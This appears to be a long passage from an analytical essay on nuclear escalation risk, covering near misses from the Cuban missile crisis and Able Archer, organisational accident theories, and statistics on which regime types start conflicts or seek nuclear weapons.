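Much of this argument seems to assume that a government about to lose its nuclear weapons would rather fire them. In their Atlantic Council paper *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) call this a false dilemma. A leader whose weapons are in danger can instead surrender, negotiate, fight back with conventional forces or hide her missiles. If the enemy has a secure second-strike capability, firing first would bring on the attack she was trying to avoid.

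They apply this to North Korea. When American bombers that can carry nuclear weapons fly near the country, there is a very small chance that they are about to destroy its leadership. If Kim Jong Un responded with nuclear weapons, the chance of a devastating American attack would be much greater. A limited strike would not help him either, because a threat to fire more missiles is not very frightening if the enemy can destroy the ones that remain. He might not even have time to fire. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in six minutes, in which a government would have to identify it, decide what to do and send orders.

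This is a strong argument against the idea that a calm leader would start a nuclear war to avoid losing her arsenal, but it is less persuasive against the rest of the theory. The safer options Kroenig and Massa list include putting bombers on alert, moving mobile missiles and even nuclear brinkmanship. In Acton's account, such steps can themselves cause escalation, because the other side may take them for preparations to attack. The six-minute calculation also applies to a single aircraft, whereas a submarine hunt may last for weeks. Kroenig and Massa concede that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly make an accidental detonation more likely, and say this may deserve further study.

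They concede less about irrational leaders, who they say might launch nuclear weapons for any reason, "including because it is Tuesday". But a leader who is losing submarines and radars is more likely to act out of fear or anger than one at peace. According to Panda and Acton's *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the US Defense Department also acknowledged in a 2019 report that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could create "nuclear use-or-lose pressures".

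### What a record without disasters can prove

Kroenig and Massa also cite past conflicts. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American B-29s, a type of bomber that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1999 India bombed Pakistani forces with Mirage 2000 jets, which are also part of its nuclear force. Neither campaign led to nuclear use. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. His restraint is slight evidence against assuming that a personalist leader will lash out when he is losing control of his forces, although Saddam also faced threats of nuclear retaliation.

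A record of crises that ended without disaster is better evidence against a large risk than a small one. Suppose there have been 30 similar crises and no disasters. If each crisis had carried a 10% risk, the chance of avoiding disaster in all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If each had carried a 1% risk, the chance would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The record is therefore good evidence against a 10% risk but hardly any evidence against a 1% risk, which would still be alarming if the disaster were a nuclear war.

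The calculation also assumes that the crises were alike. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that dual-use weapons have never plausibly been in a position to disarm an enemy, and that nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war with each other. Posen and Acton are mainly worried about a conventional war of that kind.

Leaders may also have avoided disaster because they feared it. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear competition, describes the risk of inadvertent escalation as a restraint on war. Kroenig and Massa similarly suggest that entanglement may deter attacks on dual-use systems, yet they conclude that the United States can target such systems without undue risk. But if caution helps explain why disaster has been avoided so far, that record is a poor reason to be less cautious.

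### Accidents in careful organisations

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence when disasters are too rare to count. They are central to a debate about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two features. The parts interact in ways that operators do not foresee (interactive complexity), and a failure spreads before anyone can stop it (tight coupling). He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

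Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more impressed by how rarely some hazardous organisations failed. They tried to explain the good records of organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became known as high reliability theory.

| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
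| Can leaders make safety the priority? | Yes, and this greatly improves safety | Only partly, because safety competes with other goals |
| Do backup systems help? | Yes, they compensate for parts that fail | Sometimes, but they add complexity and can hide faults |
| Can crews correct problems on the spot? | Yes, if they are well trained and trusted | Not reliably, because they cannot foresee every interaction |
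| Do organisations learn from mistakes? | Yes, through experience and practice | Often poorly, because of blame and secrecy |

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces were a hard test for normal accident theory because they had money, discipline and very strong reasons to avoid an accident. They had never caused an accidental war, but that was consistent with both theories, so Sagan looked for near misses in declassified records and examined what had caused them.

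One of his cases was a crash near Thule, an American air base in Greenland with an early-warning radar. The Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby so that, if commanders lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed onto the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion. But if the plane had hit the base and a bomb had detonated, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, just as they might in a Soviet attack. The Air Force had added the bomber to make its warnings more reliable, but the bomber could itself have caused a false warning.

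Sagan also studied false alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet missile attack. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. A defender of high reliability theory could say the backups had worked, while a critic could reply that fixing one fault had not prevented another within months.

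Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the evidence better, and that good luck as well as good design had prevented something worse. La Porte objected in 1994 that he and his colleagues had never claimed that organisations could eliminate accidents. The near misses do not show how likely a catastrophe was, because in each case some safeguards failed and others held. At Thule, for example, a catastrophe would have required both a different crash site and a nuclear detonation, which the bombs' designers had tried hard to prevent. Sagan's evidence better supports a narrower claim, that careful organisations can create dangers they do not notice. His study covered only American forces, so it cannot show whether other kinds of regime have better or worse safety records.

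### The dispute over July 1914

Trachtenberg objects to the idea of inadvertent war partly because he thinks German leaders abdicated control in 1914. He also claims, as quoted by Hymans and colleagues, that the theory depends "to a quite extraordinary degree" on one interpretation of that July's crisis. If that interpretation is wrong, strategists based their fears about nuclear war on a misunderstanding of the crisis.

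The 1914 crisis began after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, Russia supported Serbia, and Germany supported Austria-Hungary. German generals planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so every day of Russian preparation weakened their position. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that a widespread faith in offensive warfare created or magnified such dangers and helped make the crisis uncontrollable.

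Trachtenberg later gave a more qualified view in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). Russia secretly began military preparations after meetings on 24 and 25 July, and the Germans found out. Early on 30 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated settlement, but Russia ordered general mobilisation that same day. Trachtenberg says it is "largely correct" that the mobilisation stopped a political process that would normally have produced an agreement. He adds that governments had become interested in compromise only because the military preparations made war look likely.

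His critics in the forum think he underestimates how much Germany wanted war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because they expected Russia to become too strong to fight later. If so, the order in which the armies mobilised matters much less. The historian Stephen Schuker largely agrees. He accepts that some French and Russian officers also favoured an early war, but says they had little power over their governments.

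Other accounts fall between a chosen war and a loss of control. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk and quotes him saying in 1918 that circumstances had forced Germany into "a policy of utmost risk". Levy, who debated the question with Trachtenberg in 1991, concluded that war was already likely by the time of the assassination, and that leaders' options, already limited, narrowed as the crisis went on. Robert Jervis, who introduced the 2017 forum, doubts that historians will ever reach a lasting agreement.

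The dispute damages the theory of inadvertent escalation less than Trachtenberg's challenge suggests. Posen based his argument on the forces of the 1980s, Acton on modern command systems and Sagan on accident records, and none of these depends on what Bethmann wanted. China's entry into the Korean War also shows that misread signals can make a war much worse. But if historians cannot agree that 1914 was inadvertent, the theory lacks an undisputed case in which great powers went from peace to a general war that none of them wanted. The dispute also matters for comparing regimes, because a list of who started which wars would record Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August 1914 the same way whether German leaders had wanted the war, gambled on avoiding it or lost control of events.

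## Two close calls: Cuba in 1962 and Able Archer in 1983

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example of brinkmanship. Historians can follow it far more closely than the crisis of July 1914 because President Kennedy secretly taped many meetings with his advisers, and officials took notes when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, met his colleagues. Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, is harder to judge. Some historians think it nearly started a nuclear war, while others deny that there was any crisis.

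### Khrushchev's gamble and Kennedy's blockade

In May 1962 Khrushchev proposed to station nuclear missiles in Cuba in secret. He feared that Kennedy would invade the island and overthrow Fidel Castro, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey and Italy. In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok reconstruct the operation from Soviet documents, some of which the Russian defence ministry released in 2022. They call it a "remarkably poorly thought-through gamble" that needed improbably good luck to succeed.

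The Soviet military planned to ship 60 missiles and about 44,000 troops to Cuba and have the missiles ready before the Americans noticed. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, visited the island disguised as an agricultural expert and told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July the general commanding the missile division flew over the sites and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart. Vandenbroeck's *When The Past Does Not Go Away*, which reproduces more of Radchenko and Zubok's essay, adds that the Soviet commander in Cuba twice asked to move some of the missiles. Moscow refused, partly because the planners did not want to change what their superiors had approved. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, an introduction to the Russian documents, describes troops complaining of corroded equipment and generator failures in a climate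 nobody had prepared them for.

Brinkmanship works only if the rival notices the danger, so Khrushchev's secret deployment does not fit the definition well. He wanted to finish the missile bases before revealing them to Kennedy, and only then use them to deter an invasion. Until then, he risked the Americans finding the missiles and attacking, and he had every reason to hide that risk from them.

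An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. His military chiefs urged him to attack. When he asked how the Soviets would react, Air Force General Curtis LeMay assured him they would not respond, according to Time. Kennedy instead ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on 22 October. This was brinkmanship, because a clash at sea could have led to war and Kennedy was using that danger to get the missiles removed. It was also the more cautious of his main options, since it gave Khrushchev time to back down before anyone fired a shot.

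Khrushchev discussed his response with the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 22 and 23 October. According to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), he said he had wanted to "intimidate and restrain" the United States without starting a war. The Presidium considered letting the troops in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an American landing, but postponed the decision after the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, warned that it might give the Americans grounds for using their own. The Presidium turned back most of the ships still at sea, but let one carrying nuclear warheads hurry to the nearest Cuban port and let four submarines continue, each carrying a nuclear torpedo.

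### Events that neither leader ordered

The most dangerous day was Saturday 27 October. A Soviet anti-aircraft unit in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island had given the order without asking Moscow. The next morning, in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, Malinovsky (1962) reported that the unit had fired to stop the Americans from getting photographs, but did not mention who had authorised it. That afternoon he told the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, that Pliev had been "too hasty", and two and a half hours later forbade him to send up fighters, in case they collided with American planes.

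The American chiefs of staff assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack, so a local decision looked to them like deliberate escalation. This fits well with Pauly and McDermott's argument about leaders who overestimate an enemy's unity. That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In his *Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin reported being told that the American military wanted to arm the reconnaissance planes and return fire.

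On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia because its pilot had lost his way near the North Pole. The Soviets could have taken the flight for final preparations before an attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The chiefs of staff sent American fighters to protect the U-2 without realising that the planes carried nuclear missiles. *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (Blanton, 2022) quotes Kennedy as saying of the stray flight that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word".

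The crisis also produced false warnings. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan describes how, on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

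Dobbs, a journalist who wrote a history of the crisis, argues that unpredictable events like these were a greater danger than anything Kennedy or Khrushchev wanted. He is right about the immediate danger, but the leaders' earlier choices had made the accidents more likely. Kennedy wanted reconnaissance flights over Cuba, and Khrushchev had sent the missiles that could shoot the planes down. The fighters in Alaska carried nuclear weapons because the United States had raised its alert level. Schelling would have recognised this pattern, in which leaders deliberately create a dangerous situation but cannot control what follows.

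Blanton argues that the events of 27 October also frightened both leaders into making a deal before things got worse. Brinkmanship is supposed to work this way, but much of the pressure came from accidents that neither side had intended as signals.

### What happened aboard B-59

The incident involving the Soviet submarine B-59 is the best-known near miss of the crisis, but its details are the least certain. The US Navy planned to signal Soviet submarines to surface by dropping small explosive charges. Washington sent the procedure to Moscow, but the submarine captains later said they had never received it. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the captains had spoken instructions to use their nuclear torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed their boats. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear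 torpedoes.

On the night of 27 October, B-59 had to surface to recharge its batteries. Its crew had endured extreme heat, foul air and a shortage of water. American destroyers and aircraft surrounded it, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997, and the National Security Archive (2022) published his account in English. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, dazzling searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells fired near the boat. Savitsky was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said the captain could have instinctively ordered a dive and then assumed war had begun.

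| Account | Where the witness was | What it describes | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders' draft report, December 1962 | Arkhipov probably wrote it | American harassment of the submarines, but no incident on B-59 | The commanders may have hidden the incident |
| Vadim Orlov, radio intercept officer, from 1995 | On B-59, but not on the conning tower | Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo | He did not see what happened on the tower |
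| Arkhipov, 1997 | On the conning tower | A shocked captain who might have dived and fired | He avoided the nuclear question and wanted to protect the navy's reputation |
| Ryurik Ketov, 2012 | Captain of another submarine | Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov calmed him | His account is second-hand |

The accounts conflict on when Savitsky gave the order to prepare the torpedo. Orlov's published recollection places it while B-59 was still submerged and charges were exploding around it. In Ketov's version, Savitsky gave the order on the surface, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway down, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Two other crew members also recalled an order to prepare the torpedo, though neither was on the tower.

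The evidence best supports the conclusion that an exhausted captain with a nuclear weapon could easily have mistaken a signal for an attack, and that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have stopped him in time. The evidence is weaker for the popular version, in which Arkhipov vetoed a nuclear launch and saved the world. Arkhipov never claimed this himself, though he had reasons to play the incident down. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference, so nobody could ask him what he had intended. Two other officers would also have had to confirm a launch order.

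Decisions on both sides also contributed to this incident. The Presidium had let the submarines continue after the crisis began, and Kennedy had discussed using signalling charges with his advisers. Both leaders accepted some risk of an incident at sea, but Kennedy did not know that the submarines carried nuclear weapons.

### What the leaders believed, and why they stepped back

Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that war was possible. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022), Kennedy told his brother during the crisis that the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and even. Khrushchev told the Presidium at the start of the crisis that an American attack and a Soviet response could grow into a large-scale war.

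Khrushchev began to retreat before the worst day of the crisis. Notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive record that on 25 October he proposed removing the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, and argued that it was not worth bringing the situation "to the boiling point". Every member present supported him. On 27 October he thought that the Americans would probably not attack, but that nobody could guarantee it. Even so, the notes from that day record him also asking for the removal of American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, though he soon dropped the demand about Pakistan.

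On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to dismantle the missiles. Robert Kennedy had secretly told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey. But the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive record Dobrynin's report of the offer later in the session than the decision to dismantle. If the notes follow the order of discussion, Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he knew about the concession on Turkey. Fear of an American attack, or of losing control, would then explain his decision better than the deal.

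Kennedy was also more willing to compromise than he appeared in public. The National Security Archive describes him as a diplomatic trader who would do anything he could to avoid war. His secretary of state prepared a fallback plan in which the United Nations would propose the exchange of missiles, so that Kennedy could accept it without seeming to give in to Moscow. The plan was not needed because Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms.

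Khrushchev took the larger initial risk. He sent the missiles, hid them from the Americans and gave officers thousands of miles away weapons that he could not reliably control. But it is less clear that he had a higher risk tolerance. He seems to have thought the plan would work, and he offered a way out within days of seeing the danger clearly, which suggests that he had underestimated the risk.

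If Kennedy had knowingly accepted his estimated one in three chance of nuclear war to avoid conceding, the risk-tolerance formula would imply that conceding was at least a third as bad for him as the war. His secret offer makes that hard to believe. He was more likely describing a danger that already existed and that he could not fully remove by conceding. Because leaders often inherit part of the risk they face, the total risk in a crisis is a poor measure of how much they would choose to accept. Scholars who code the outcome, as Kroenig does, usually record an American victory, which also leaves out the concessions both sides made.

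### The exercise, the warning programme and the false alarm

Relations between the superpowers were bad again in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board after it strayed into Soviet airspace. In October the United States invaded Grenada while preparing to put new medium-range missiles in West Germany. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill and had not appeared in public since August.

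Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, the Soviet army attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on eastern European cities and then a larger attack. It was a command-post rehearsal, but it came at the end of a series of manoeuvres for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes new features of the exercise, including aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads and messages that moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert.

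Soviet intelligence had meanwhile started RYaN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, named with the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". Its officers wanted to watch for signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, and hoped a computer would combine thousands of these clues into a warning. The American intelligence report that Jones and colleagues published describes a model with 40,000 weighted factors, which calculated that Soviet power would be only 45% of American power by 1984.

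How much anyone relied on RYaN is disputed. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article based on archives across eastern Europe, Miles argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB, the Soviet security service, did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986. About a month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about the programme were still to come. The head of East German foreign intelligence called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

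Even an unfinished system could have distorted what leaders heard. KGB officers abroad had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it. If officers at ten stations each reported a rumour they thought was probably false, headquarters might read the reports as ten independent signs of danger, especially if the officers left out their doubts.

The most serious known false alarm came six weeks before Able Archer. On 26 September a Soviet satellite warning system, in service for about a year, falsely detected a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that it was an error. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with preventing a panicked retaliation by breaking protocol and not informing his superiors. Miles writes that the General Staff heard his conclusion and accepted it at once. If Miles is right,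 Petrov was one of several people who rejected the alarm.

Miles infers that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack, because frightened officers would have challenged Petrov. The same alarm could have been far more dangerous at a tenser moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false alarm on a given night and would certainly detect a real attack. If officers think the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100,000, an alarm should raise it to about 1%. If they already think it is 1 in 1,000, the alarm should raise it to about 50%. The false alarm rate is the same in both cases, but officers in a crisis have more reason to believe an alarm. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, Torigian (2021) suggests that the Petrov incident may therefore reveal more about stability in a crisis than Able Archer does.

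### Was there a war scare?

The claim that Able Archer nearly caused a war began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow had sent its foreign stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and he concluded that Soviet leaders feared an attack. But American intelligence analysts judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict.

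Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe in 1983, later disagreed. That year he saw signs that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert. His commander asked whether American forces should raise their own readiness, and Perroots advised him to wait and watch. In a memo he wrote as he retired in 1989, he reported that the Soviet alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He asked what might have happened if the Americans had responded in kind.

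His memo prompted an independent investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Its 1990 report drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and it thought some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack. It cited an unusually large number of spy flights, a halt to other military flights from 4 to 10 November, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons to combat units. It praised Perroots's decision but called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had warned him how Soviet thinking was changing.

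*The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) disputes both the details and the conclusion. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) states that the Soviets loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Miles replies that Perroots's evidence concerned aircraft on alert with an electronic jamming pod, which does not prove that they carried live nuclear weapons ready for use. He adds that Perroots considered the Soviet interest in the exercise normal at the time, and later changed his mind because of Gordievsky's story, not new information about the aircraft.

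Miles's case is strongest on the Soviet leadership. The Politburo (formerly the Presidium) held an emergency meeting after the airliner disaster, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise had never come before it. Several senior officers denied that anyone had expected an attack. The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, when frightened commanders would have kept the alert in place. Soviet officers were also listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

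Some of his other evidence is weaker. The East German defence minister calmly briefed his leader about the exercise on 14 September, nearly two months before it began, so the briefing shows what he expected rather than how anyone reacted. The Soviet officers gave most of their interviews years later and may not have wanted to admit to panic. KGB archives remain closed. Miles also accepts that some units went on alert, though he regards this as routine signalling.

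His findings and Perroots's can therefore both be partly right. There is no good evidence that the Soviet leadership considered striking first, but local forces could still have been unusually ready, and an American alert might have alarmed them further. The board was more cautious on this point than many popular accounts. It wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned", but acknowledged that it was hard to judge how concerned they were.

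In November 2025 the National Security Archive (2025) republished 15 pages about Able Archer that the US State Department had quietly deleted from an official history. They include Perroots's memo and a reply from two senior CIA officials, who accepted that Soviet air forces had been on "an abnormally high alert posture". The officials conceded that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended a precautionary American alert, with serious consequences. Their reply supports Perroots's concern about escalation more than the idea that Moscow was about to attack.

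The Archive also published, for the first time, a CIA report on how the Soviet bloc expected a nuclear war to begin. It describes a Soviet doctrine that favoured a massive first strike once NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons. The new American missiles in Europe gave Soviet leaders more reason to strike first. If they had believed a false warning, their own plans would have pushed them towards doing so. But the CIA analysts wrote that they did not know how much of the war scare was real fear and how much Soviet agencies had created or used for their own purposes.

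One Soviet document in the collection is harder to reconcile with Miles's calm witnesses. In February 1984 a colonel wrote in a confidential military journal that NATO's 1983 exercises had been difficult to distinguish from preparations for real aggression. He may have exaggerated to keep fellow officers vigilant. But he wrote three months after Able Archer, whereas many of Miles's witnesses spoke more than twenty years later.

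### What the cases suggest about regimes

The Soviet Union was an institutionalised autocracy in both years. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz class it as a party-based regime in their widely used dataset of autocracies. Stalin's personalist rule had ended with his death in 1953, and Khrushchev's colleagues had enough power to force him out in 1964. Neither case is therefore direct evidence of how a personalist regime handles accident risk.

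Yet Khrushchev's colleagues did little to restrain him in 1962. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Presidium, warned him of "dangerous or even catastrophic consequences", but according to HistoryNet, Khrushchev cut the discussion short. Fifteen other leaders signed the plan. Radchenko and Zubok see the crisis as an example of where the "whims of an autocratic ruler" can lead. The signatures point to a limit on his power, however. Khrushchev wanted them so that nobody could disown the operation if it failed, and he would hardly have needed that protection if his colleagues had no power to punish him for a failure.

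The same committee then unanimously supported Khrushchev's retreat. A leader who faces little opposition can abandon a bad policy as quickly as he adopted it. Kennedy had to resist military advisers who wanted an attack, and he kept the missile trade secret. Fear of looking weak to voters and allies may have made an open compromise harder for him than for Khrushchev.

The democratic side was more cautious in some ways but not in others. In October 1962 Kennedy was more careful than Khrushchev had been in May, and he rejected an invasion recommended by advisers who did not know that dozens of nuclear warheads were already in Cuba. But American ships and aircraft harassed Soviet submarines that carried nuclear torpedoes, and American fighters carried nuclear missiles without their commanders' knowledge. In 1983 NATO added realistic features to a nuclear exercise during a very tense autumn,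 while the Soviet officers who received Petrov's alarm did nothing rash.

There is better evidence that Soviet reporting distorted what leaders heard. In June 1962, a military adviser tried to tell Khrushchev that American spy planes would find the missiles, and Malinovsky kicked the adviser under the table. The later findings about the palm trees apparently never reached Khrushchev, so the plan looked safer to him than it was. But bad reporting cannot be the whole explanation, because Khrushchev ignored some of the information he did receive, including Mikoyan's direct warning that there was nowhere to hide the missiles.

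RYaN could have caused the opposite error. It encouraged spies to report threats they did not believe in, which made peacetime seem more dangerous than it was. A leader who believed such reports could fire first because he thought an attack was coming. So a regime that distorts information can become dangerous by exaggerating threats as well as by concealing them.

American reporting was also poor. According to The American Scholar, the CIA believed in 1962 that there were about 4,000 Soviet troops and technicians in Cuba, when there were about 42,000. In 1983 the Defense Intelligence Agency took a week to report that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, and the president's daily intelligence briefings did not mention the Soviet reaction during the exercise. The State Department later asked for a version of the 1984 assessment that omitted every reference to Able Archer, to give to NATO allies.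 An independent board criticised these failures, but only six years later and in secret.

### Learning from disasters that did not happen

The B-59 incident, like the near misses that Sagan studied, does not show how likely a catastrophe was, because nobody knows how reliable the remaining safeguards were. Suppose a panicking submarine captain can launch a nuclear torpedo only if his colleagues fail to calm him, the officers whose consent he needs agree, and the torpedo crew obeys. If each safeguard independently fails 10% of the time, one panic in 1,000 will end in a launch. If each fails 30% of the time, 27 in 1,000 will. The story of Arkhipov calming Savitsky is consistent with either failure rate.

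The failures might not be independent either. The same heat, exhaustion and explosions affected everyone on B-59, so if the captain was convinced that war had begun, his officers might have been too. After a launch, Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had to decide how to respond, in a crisis that a nuclear explosion had already transformed.

The absence of a crisis is equally hard to interpret. Torigian compares the tension of 1983 to kindling and Able Archer to a match. The exercise may have failed to start a fire because there was little kindling or because the match was too weak. Soviet observers watched a similar exercise every year and knew much of the script, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to something unfamiliar.

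Counting near misses is also an unreliable way to compare regimes. The Soviet submarine commanders kept the B-59 incident quiet for more than thirty years, and Sagan found many American accidents because the United States had declassified the records. An open government may look more accident-prone because outsiders can learn about its accidents. Miles warns of the opposite problem, where writers repeat one another's claims until a single witness, here Gordievsky, seems to be many.

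The lessons leaders draw from crises can affect later events even when those lessons are wrong. After Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Americans should reassure them. Torigian thinks Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped persuade him to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right that there was no war scare, a mistaken belief in a near miss made Reagan more cautious. Khrushchev had drawn a more dangerous lesson from the Suez crisis of 1956, six years before he sent missiles to Cuba. He wrongly believed that his nuclear threats had ended the crisis.

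## Statistics on regime type, war and nuclear crises

Two crises between the same two rivals are too few to compare regimes. Political scientists have compared many more governments, but have mostly studied which ones start conflicts, seek nuclear weapons or get their way in a crisis.

### Which autocracies start conflicts

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared autocracies with one another and with democracies. Like most researchers in this field, she counted militarised disputes, which range from a threat to use force to a full-scale war. She sorted autocracies by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and by whether civilians or military officers ran the regime.

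| | Civilian regime | Military regime |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can remove the leader | "Machine", such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | "Junta", such as Argentina from 1976 to 1983 |
| One leader dominates | "Boss", such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq | "Strongman", such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but the other three types of autocracy started more conflicts than machines did. The largest differences were among the autocracies, which seriously weakens the assumption that autocracies in general are aggressive.

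Weeks gives two reasons why personalist leaders use force more often. Nobody around them can reliably punish or remove them for being too belligerent, and they tend to have personal traits that make them readier to use force. Juntas need a separate explanation, because officers can remove a junta's leader. Weeks argues that officers are less sceptical of military force than civilian insiders are, so a leader who answers to them has less reason to hold back. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons and the junta's president risked being removed if the war went badly, as he was within days of the defeat.

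Weak punishment and the selection of violent leaders are hard to tell apart as causes of aggression, since personalist regimes have both. Researchers could try to separate them by following individual leaders as they accumulate power. A leader should become more aggressive as fewer people can remove him if weak punishment is the cause, but should have been aggressive from the start if selection is.

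Weak domestic punishment and insulation should both matter little in a shared accident that the leader cannot escape, but selection might matter more. A leader who took power in a coup has survived a gamble that kills many who try it, and he may overrate his luck or skill as a result. He could carry that confidence into decisions about reactors, missiles or AI. But this is a guess about personality, and statistics on who starts conflicts do not test it. A leader could also be quick to use force against weak neighbours and still be terrified of accidents.

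### Which regimes seek nuclear weapons

Way and Weeks studied the decision to pursue a nuclear bomb, which is closer to nuclear risk. For the years up to 1999, they measured personalism with eight questions about each autocracy, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the ruling committee merely approved his decisions. For later years, they used another researcher's update of an existing classification. They compared personalist regimes with all other governments from 1946 to 2009.

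Scholars disagree about which countries had nuclear weapons programmes and when. For example, Singh and Way count Libya and Egypt, while Jo and Gartzke leave them out but include Sweden and Yugoslavia. Way and Weeks ran their analysis with both sets of dates. The figures below come from the January 2012 draft of their 2014 article.

| Result | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
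| Share of personalist regimes' years spent pursuing nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of other regimes' years | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit for personalist regimes, compared with others, after adjustments | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If other regimes had a 2% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, a personalist regime with five times the odds would have about a 9% chance. That is a large difference, but even with Singh and Way's dates, personalist regimes spent 93% of their years not pursuing nuclear weapons.

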